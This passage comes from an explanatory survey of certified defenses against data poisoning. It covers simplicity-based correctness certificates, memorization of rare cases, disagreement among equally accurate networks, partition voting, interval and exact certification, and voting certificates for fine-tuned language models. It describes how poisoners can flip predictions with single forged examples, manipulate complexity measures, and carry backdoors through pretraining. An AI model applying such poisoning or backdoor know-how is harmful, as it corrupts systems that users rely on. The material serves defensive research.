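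| Budget b | Fewest sign changes for "positive" | Fewest sign changes for "negative" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | positive, [7, 9) |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | positive, [5, 7) |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | positive, [3, 5) |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | positive, [2, 4) |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | positive, [1, 3) |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | positive, [1, 2) |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | abstain |
| 7 or 8 | 1 | 0 | negative, [0, 1) |
| 9 to 16 | 0 | 0 | abstain |

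(For budgets of 9 and above, their own table gives a complexity of 1, but both constant rules are then within the budget, so the value should be 0.)

The label reverses because a budget of 7 lets the learner discard all seven positive examples. The all-negative rule, which has no sign changes, is then the simplest available. A user who chose a budget of 8 to be cautious and read only the label would get the opposite answer from a user who chose 5.

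The output "negative, [0, 1)" is guaranteed only if the target is constant. A constant target that contradicts at most eight of these examples must be negative everywhere. The learner would therefore output "negative" at every other input too, so the label gives no information specific to this test point.

If a user keeps the complexity level fixed, changing the budget never reverses a certified label. Every rule within a budget of 5 is also within a budget of 8, so if all the sufficiently simple rules within the smaller budget label the point positive, the rules within the larger one can't all label it negative.

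But such a user gets a certificate for only a few budgets. If the target changes sign at most once, the learner certifies "positive" for budgets of 4 and 5. With at most three sign changes, it does so for budgets of 2 and 3, and with at most seven, only for a budget of 0. At smaller budgets no rule that simple fits the data, and at larger ones the simple rules that fit disagree about the prediction. The user therefore needs to decide on both the budget and the maximum number of sign changes, preferably before seeing any labels, because otherwise it is easy to pick the pair that supports a preferred answer.

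Showing the user the whole table would help. The budget was an output in the 2022 definition. Blum and Saless made it an input mainly to keep the presentation clear, and they note that their algorithms can return results for every budget. The third column lists everything that could make "positive" wrong: a target with at least nine sign changes and no false examples, at least seven sign changes and one false example, at least five and two, and so on. A user who finds all of these implausible can accept the label without choosing one budget.

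### Rare cases that are real

A limit on complexity can rule out correct rules that have exceptions, as many do. Suppose that point 3 in the ten-point example has a genuine negative label because the correct rule makes an exception there. The correct rule then has three sign changes. Now a new input arrives with the value 3. With a budget of 0, the learner outputs "negative", because every rule that fits the data labels 3 as negative. With a budget of 1, it can treat the label at 3 as false, so it outputs "positive, [1, 3)".

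A user who expects one sign change will treat this wrong label as certain, even though the training set contains an identical case with the right label. The guarantee is still true, since the target isn't as simple as the user assumed.

The learner can't dismiss an exception that has more than b examples. With three negative examples at 3 and a budget of b = 2, it would output "negative" with c_low = 2, and the user would learn that one sign change is too few. The danger comes from exceptions with at most b examples, including those with none.

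*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why such cases may be common. It models data as a mixture of many distinct groups, such as photographs of birds divided by species and viewpoint. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a *long tail*. A learner may be unable to predict a group's label until it has seen an example from that group. But it can't tell from a single example whether the example belongs to a group that will appear again or is an outlier that won't. To get close to the best possible accuracy, a learner has to fit these single examples, even though some are outliers or mislabeled.

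Feldman works through a case with 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, where the frequency of the i-th most common group is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable, which is about 15% with ten classes. By similar arithmetic, about 42% of new inputs come from groups with at most ten training examples, so a learner with a budget of 10 could dismiss all the evidence about any one of these groups. The share of inputs at risk is below 42%, because many of these groups would follow the simple rule anyway.

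Accuracy on rare cases conflicts with certification because it requires the learner to rely on single records, which are also the easiest thing for a poisoner to forge. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), the theory assumes that the algorithm can't reliably tell true atypical examples from noise.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared how often models predicted an image's label when trained with and without that image. For about 32% of the images, including the image raised this rate by at least 30 percentage points. Removing these images from training reduced test accuracy by about 3.4%, compared with 2.6% for a random set of the same size.

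They also found 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, for which accuracy depended strongly on particular memorized training images. For 1,298 of them, it depended strongly on only one. These experiments did not involve poisoning or certificates, but they suggest that an attacker could change some predictions by falsifying a single well-chosen example.

Suppressing memorization can raise or lower test accuracy. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave each training image an extra random label and penalized the network if its internal features made that label predictable. This raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, but even a weak penalty reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

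Feldman argues that any loss of accuracy can fall disproportionately on less common subgroups. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why atypical handwritten digits are so sensitive to privacy-preserving training, which limits the influence of each example. A bank that relied on a simplicity assumption could likewise make most of its wrong but certified predictions about applicants with unusual circumstances.

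Raising the complexity limit to allow for exceptions doesn't solve this. One exception takes two extra sign changes and could be anywhere, so allowing it in the ten-point example removes every certificate at new inputs. A user can keep some certificates only by knowing more about the exceptions, such as where they can occur or how wide they must be. The reported interval at least shows the risk, because "positive, [1, 3)" means one exception at this input would make the label wrong. A bank could for this reason have a person review unusual applications.

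### When poison changes the measure

The global margin and the interval probability mass both depend on the training examples, so an attacker may be able to make the true rule look complex. Suppose the training set has positive examples at 1 to 6 and negative ones at 9 to 12, and the true rule turns negative at 7.5. The user correctly assumes that this boundary is at least 0.75 from the test point and from every genuine example. The attacker then adds a correctly labeled positive example at 7.4, only 0.1 from the boundary.

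If the learner measured the margin against every example it received, the target would no longer count as simple enough. Any rule that correctly labels the test point 8.3 negative and keeps the required distance from every example would have to contradict all seven positive examples. The all-positive rule has no boundary and contradicts only the four negative examples. The learner would therefore certify the wrong label, "positive", for any budget from 4 to 6, even though the attacker added only one example and the user's assumption about the margin was true.

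Blum and Saless prevent this by assigning each classifier the lowest complexity it has on any possible clean dataset. The real clean dataset is one of these, so the target is never rated more complex than it really is. In the example, the learner may leave out the point at 7.4, which makes the target simple enough again. Either label for 8.3 now requires leaving out only one example, so the learner abstains for any budget of 1 or more.

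The drawback is that wrong classifiers also become harder to rule out. The test point 2.5 shows this in the same data without the added example. If attackers could change labels but not add examples, a rule that labels 2.5 negative would have to keep its boundary far enough from all ten points. It would have to label points 2 and 3 negative, then their neighbours, which are only 1 away, and so on until it had labelled all six positive points negative. The learner could therefore certify "positive" for a budget of 5. If attackers can add examples, they may have added both points 2 and 3. Leaving those two out is enough to label 2.5 negative, so the certified budget falls to 1.

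Adding examples can't make a wrong classifier look simpler under the global margin, because each added example is another point that the boundary must avoid or the learner must leave out. But it can if complexity is measured by interval probability mass. In the original ten-point example with a budget of 3, the simplest rule that labels 2.5 negative has a complexity of about 10.2, mainly because one of its intervals contains no examples. If an attacker adds three negative examples around 2.5, the rule's complexity falls to 7.0, and a user who allows complexities up to 8 loses the certificate.

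An attacker may therefore gain by adding examples, which was never true for sign changes. Blum and Saless rule this out in their algorithm for interval probability mass by assuming the attacker only changes labels, which leaves the number of examples in each interval the same.

### When no classifier in the class is right

Balcan and colleagues proposed another way to deal with exceptions. Their extension to targets outside the class lets the user set a tolerance ν for errors on clean examples. If the attacker stays within the certified budget, a certified label can be wrong only where every classifier in the class with a clean error of at most ν is also wrong.

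Suppose again that point 3 is a genuine exception, the class allows one sign change, and ν is 10%, or one example in ten. At the input 3, the best rule that outputs "positive" makes 1 mistake and the best rule that outputs "negative" makes 3, so the learner certifies "positive" with a budget of 1. That prediction is wrong, but so is the prediction of every rule in the class that makes at most one mistake on the clean data. The extension accurately describes the error on the rare case but doesn't prevent it.

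The user has to supply ν because the data can't determine it, since a genuine exception and a false example each count as one mistake. If ν is so low that no classifier in the class is acceptable, the definition places no restriction on the output. If ν is too high, the learner abstains too often. Balcan and colleagues prove that the inputs that keep their certificates under every attack are exactly those on which all classifiers with clean error at most 2η + ν agree.

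This extension is useful for a small class that almost contains the target. In a highly flexible class, by contrast, too many classifiers have low error. If h₀ and h₁ both fit the data perfectly but disagree on x, both are acceptable at ν = 0 and at any higher tolerance, so the learner still has to abstain.

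## What can be guaranteed for neural networks, which can fit almost any labels?

A neural network computes its output using many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to fit the examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much networks can fit by replacing every training label with a random one. On CIFAR-10, an image network with 1.6 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 9.8% on new images, about what guessing gives with ten classes. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories, and about 90% with the usual regularization turned on. Networks could also fit random labels when random noise replaced the images.

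Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n different inputs with d features. The first layer combines the features into a single number, so that each input has its own position on a line. Each input also has its own unit, which outputs zero up to a point just before that input and then rises. We can set the units' weights one at a time from left to right, giving each input its required label without changing the outputs for inputs further left.

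We can apply this to certificates by counting the test input as one more point. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 features each, so 2 × 50,001 + 3,072 = 103,074 weights are enough to fit every training label and give a new image any label. If the hypothesis class contains all networks of this kind, any label for a new image is consistent with clean data, so a reliable learner must abstain on every new image. The theorem covers only this simple design, but image networks that can fit 50,000 arbitrary labels can very probably fit one more.

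### What the class contains and what training produces

When Zhang and colleagues trained the same small network on the true CIFAR-10 labels, again without regularization, it classified 86% of new images correctly. The class also contains networks that fit the training data but misclassify almost all other images, but ordinary training on true labels doesn't produce them. Even networks trained on random labels do more than memorize them. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that such training aligns the weights with the main directions in which the images vary, and that this can help the network learn a new task later.

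We could therefore look only at the networks that training is likely to produce, and ask whether they agree. Researchers call disagreement between models of similar accuracy *predictive multiplicity*. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues measured it in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), using five kinds of medical image, including blood cells, chest X-rays and breast ultrasounds. They trained 1,500 networks, 50 for each combination of dataset and network design. The networks in each group of 50 differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer.

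The share of test images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasounds. For half of the ultrasound patients, the diagnosis could depend on a random number unrelated to them. The small size of the ultrasound dataset, with 546 training images and 156 test images, probably explains part of the disagreement.

The networks were "equally accurate" only in a loose sense. The main statistical test distinguished only two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiment from the best of their group, but that test is conservative, and some ultrasound networks differed in accuracy by as much as 16%. A second test, which compared networks image by image, distinguished many more. For one design on abdominal scans, only 12% of the other networks were indistinguishable from the best one. Training the networks entirely from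 scratch might have produced more disagreement, since they all started from the same pretrained weights except in the last layer.

Lockfisch and colleagues compared two versions of one design, with 5.3 million and 19.5 million weights, and the larger networks did not disagree more. On retinal scans, the larger version raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. That share rose by 12.8 points on breast ultrasounds and barely changed on the other three datasets. Adding classifiers can lower the budget of a class-based certificate but never raise it. But both versions have far more weights than training images, so such a certificate was probably unattainable for either, and the extra capacity helped training find better networks.

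### Why agreement between trained networks is not a certificate

Lockfisch and colleagues also tried a cautious rule, which gives a diagnosis only if two, five or ten networks all agree. This generally made predictions more accurate and more consistent. El-Yaniv and Wiener's unanimity rule is similar, but it requires agreement among *all* the classifiers that fit the data. Under realizability, those classifiers must include the target function, whereas ten trained networks might not include it. On the X-rays, networks often agreed on the same wrong answer, and adding more networks did not reveal the error.

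The usual measures of multiplicity also give little weight to a single model that disagrees with the rest. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes one such measure, pairwise disagreement, which is the share of pairs of models that give an input different labels. If 49 networks label an input positive and one labels it negative, 49 of the 1,225 pairs disagree, or 4%. This is a reasonable summary of how arbitrary the prediction is, but a correctness certificate would fail because the one network that disagrees might be right.

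Poisoning makes agreement even less informative. All 50 networks in each group learned from the same training set, so a successful attack on that set, such as a reliable backdoor, could make all of them agree on the attacker's wrong label.

Removing disagreement between models after training doesn't solve the problem. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, propose several ways to reduce disagreement within the Rashomon set, the set of models with similar accuracy. One is to correct outliers, meaning examples whose labels none of the good models can predict. Another is to find pairs of models that disagree near a test point and adjust their predictions to reduce bias. These methods can make decisions more consistent, but the classifiers that gave the other answer still fit the original data. An outlier may also be one of the rare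 but genuine cases Feldman describes, and correcting it would then remove true information.

### A preference for simple functions

Many researchers explain the success of trained networks by *simplicity bias*, which *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes as a tendency toward simple functions that exists even before training. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that picking a network's weights at random usually produces a simple function. In some experiments, changing the set-up to weaken this tendency made networks generalize worse.

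This bias cannot supply the assumption that Blum and Saless need, that the target function is simple, because it is a property of the learner and provides no evidence about the target. In the ten-point example, the target that turns negative at 6.5 and the one that is also negative around 2.5 produce the same ten labels. Training on those labels with the same random seed therefore produces the same network in both cases, with the same answer at 2.5. If the simplicity bias is strong, that answer will probably be "positive", which is right for the first target but wrong for the second.

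Simple functions aren't always the best choice on real data either. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) altered networks' bias toward simple functions by learning a new activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output) for each dataset. The altered networks generalized better than standard ones because they learned more complex functions.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that simplicity bias doesn't fully explain even good average accuracy. The theorems behind structural risk minimization concern the simplicity of a *class*, while the newer explanations concern the simplicity of an individual network, such as small weights or a short description. No theorem connects these properties to a small gap between training error and population loss. In their view, calling the property "simplicity" makes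 a substantive assumption about the world look like an established principle. A guarantee for one prediction would need an even stronger assumption, because a network that is accurate on average can still be wrong on a particular input.

In principle, a user could still make that assumption explicitly. This would require defining a complexity measure that matches what network training favours, then finding the simplest function that fits the data and contradicts the prediction. Blum and Saless give no algorithm that does this for neural networks.

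### Certifying only that the prediction would stay the same

A stability certificate guarantees only that a bounded attack could not have changed the prediction. Certifying this requires considering many possible datasets for one training procedure, whereas certifying correctness requires considering many possible classifiers for one dataset. Classifiers that a network could represent but the procedure would never produce don't matter for stability, so a flexible class is not an obstacle in itself.

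Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave a method of this kind that works with any deterministic classifier, including deep networks:

1. Divide the training set into k parts. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the content of that example, so adding or removing one example never moves another.
2. Train a separate network on each part. Training must be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed.
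3. Give a new input the label that the most networks vote for. If there is a tie, the label that comes first in a fixed order wins.

An added or removed example affects only one part of the training data, so it can change at most one network's vote. Suppose 50 networks classify a photograph, and 32 vote for "frog", 12 for "deer" and 6 for "cat". The worst attack moves votes from "frog" to "deer". After nine changed votes, "frog" still wins by 23 to 21. After ten, the result is 22 to 22, and "deer" wins the tie because it comes first alphabetically. The prediction therefore cannot change if the attacker adds or removes at most nine examples.

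As in nearest-neighbour voting, the certificate depends on half the gap between the top two labels. Altering an example counts as two changes because it can affect two parts, so this certificate covers only four altered photographs.

The proof works in both directions, so it applies even though the user has only the received data. If the clean data differ from the received data by at most nine examples, the vote among networks trained on the clean data would also have been "frog".

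### Stable and wrong

A stability certificate does not guarantee that a prediction is correct, for example that the photograph shows a frog. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a learner that always outputs the all-negative classifier. Its predictions can be certified as stable for any poisoning budget because it ignores its training data. A bank that used it would wrongly refuse every applicant who deserved a loan, and each refusal would be certified as stable.

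A vote among networks can fail in the same way. If all 50 networks make the same mistake about a photograph, their wrong prediction receives the largest possible certificate. A user can treat a stable prediction as correct only if they know that training on clean data would have given the right answer, which is usually what they want to find out about a new input.

Certified accuracy, which Jia and colleagues reported for nearest-neighbour voting, doesn't show whether the prediction for a new input is correct either. It is an average over a test set, and researchers can calculate it only because they know the true labels of that set.

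### More parts, less data in each

No certificate from voting can exceed k/2, so tolerating more poison requires more parts, which leaves each network fewer examples to learn from. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on 60,000 MNIST digits and 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column gives the largest number of added or removed examples at which at least half of the test images kept a correct label.

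| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Attack tolerated for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

On digits, which a network can learn from very few examples, using more parts reduced accuracy only slightly and increased the tolerance. On photographs, going from 50 parts to 250 reduced both. With 1,000 parts, the vote was right less than half the time even without an attack. Nine photographs are only 0.018% of the training set, so the defence is weak even for a moderately difficult task. Some conflict between learning and tolerance is unavoidable because of the order-dη limit on what any learner can achieve.

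Levine and Feizi obtained much better results against an attacker who can change labels but not images. Each network can then learn features from all the images without using labels, and it needs the labels in its own part only to connect those features to classes. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, the accuracy of one network rose from 23.2% to 75.8%, and the vote reached 89.0%. For half the test images, the vote would stay correct even if an attacker changed 392 labels. When the task was to tell 1s from 7s, every image that the method classified correctly would stay correct even with 5,952 of the 13,007 labels changed, or nearly 46%. The method misclassified 4.5% of images without any attack.

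*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by training several networks on each example. A false example then reaches more networks, but the defender knows which ones and can count how many of their votes support the winning label. The improvement may be limited. Wang and colleagues show that if their conjecture about poisoning is true, voting among networks trained on separate parts of the data is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the networks learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

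### Following every possible training run

Voting requires the defender to train many networks. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies a single network by calculating, for each weight, a range that includes every value an attack could produce.

Suppose a weight starts at 1, and training subtracts 0.1 times the average gradient of four examples. (A gradient measures how strongly an example pushes the weight up or down.) If the gradients are 0.2, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.4, their average is 0.2 and the new weight is 0.98. Now suppose an attacker can replace one example, but training limits every gradient to between −1 and 1. The attacker can raise the average to at most 0.5, by replacing −0.2 with 1, or lower it to at least −0.15, by replacing a 0.4 with −1. The new weight therefore lies between 0.95 and 1.015. The gradients in the next step depend on this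 weight, which is known only within a range, so the range usually widens as training continues.

After the last step, the method checks whether every combination of weights within the ranges gives the test input the same label. If so, Sosnin and colleagues call the prediction "certified stable". They call it "certified correct" if that label is also the true one. Unlike the correctness that Balcan and colleagues certify, this requires someone to supply the true label first, so the method can certify only stability for a new input whose label is unknown.

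The guarantee assumes that the order of the examples, the starting weights and the training settings are fixed and outside the attacker's influence. The method is fast, but its ranges are often wider than necessary because it assumes the attacker can choose the worst examples separately for each weight, which no real attack could do. On a toy problem with 128 training points and one false label, the ranges were 22 times wider in total than the exact ones.

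The networks were small, one with a single layer of 50 units, and larger networks of the same type had weaker guarantees. Sosnin and colleagues used bigger networks for retinal scans and steering a car, but they fixed the earlier layers and certified only the retraining of the last ones. On retinal scans, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 of the 3,000 new scans in a batch could have false labels. On MNIST with false labels, the method took a few seconds and a vote among 3,000 networks took about 20 hours, but the vote always gave stronger guarantees.

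*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) eliminates this looseness by treating the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem. A 0-or-1 variable for each example records whether the attacker changes it, and a solver searches for the changes that do the most damage. If the solver finishes, it has found the worst possible attack and an exact guarantee. If it runs out of time, it still returns a valid but weaker guarantee.

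This works only on very small problems so far. The models were all linear, and the largest dataset had 320 training examples. On a dataset with 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attack changed fewer than six labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100. Earlier methods based on ranges guaranteed only 0% accuracy in these experiments, so the exact method is an improvement at this scale. In the classification experiments, it certifies the worst accuracy on a test set with known labels, under the same assumptions about fixed starting weights and order, so it doesn't certify that the label of a new input is correct either.

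### Text and tool calls

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects those that follow. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to this case. It distinguishes *stability*, a guarantee that an attack can't change the output, from *validity*, a guarantee that an attack can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often more useful because many changes of wording are harmless.

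It can also be much easier to certify that poisoning won't produce a particular harmful token than that it won't change the output at all. Suppose 20 models vote on the next token, with nine votes for "You", nine for "To" and two for a harmful token, and "You" wins the tie. One added training example can move a vote from "You" to "To" and change the output. But for the harmful token to win outright, the attacker must take votes from both leaders. Five changed votes bring it only to a tie at seven, so the attacker needs to change six.

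In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of an assistant using software tools into 500 parts. They fine-tuned a copy of a language model with one billion weights on each part, and the copies voted on each tool call. For the typical test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the vote to a different valid tool call. The vote picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model, so about a third of its choices were wrong even without an attack. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor increased the time per answer from 0.3 seconds to 150. Running them in parallel on enough processors would remove most of the delay but would not reduce the total computation.

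They also fine-tuned three models with one, two and four billion weights on human judgements of which replies are better. They used only 20 parts for this, so the certificates could cover at most nine poisoned examples. The table shows the average number of tokens they could certify at the start of a reply. The stability figures come from a version of voting that adds a run-off between the leading tokens.

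| Poisoned examples | Tokens that cannot change | Tokens before a specified unsafe reply could appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 to 8.3 | 20.5 to 25.4 |
| 5 | 3.2 to 4.5 | 18.5 to 21.8 |
| 9 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 8.2 to 9.2 |

The validity figures are for one specified unsafe reply, and an equally harmful reply in different words could still get through. Ghitu and Wicker report larger numbers for batches of 100 prompts, at least 21 tokens with nine poisoned examples. Those figures are calculated on the assumption that the attacker must use one poisoned dataset for the whole batch, which leaves less of the poisoning budget for each prompt. They are also averages over the batch, so they offer less protection against an attacker who targets a single reply.

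Voting may also help against attacks that are too large for any certificate to cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the human judgements with a known attack, it succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and at most 5.7% against the vote. This result covers only one attack, and a different one might succeed more often.

These language-model certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. The 500 tool-using models started as copies of the same pretrained model, so false documents in its pretraining text could influence every vote. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors from pretraining can survive later training on clean data. To extend the certificate to this stage, a defender would have to train each voting model from scratch on its own part of the pretraining text.
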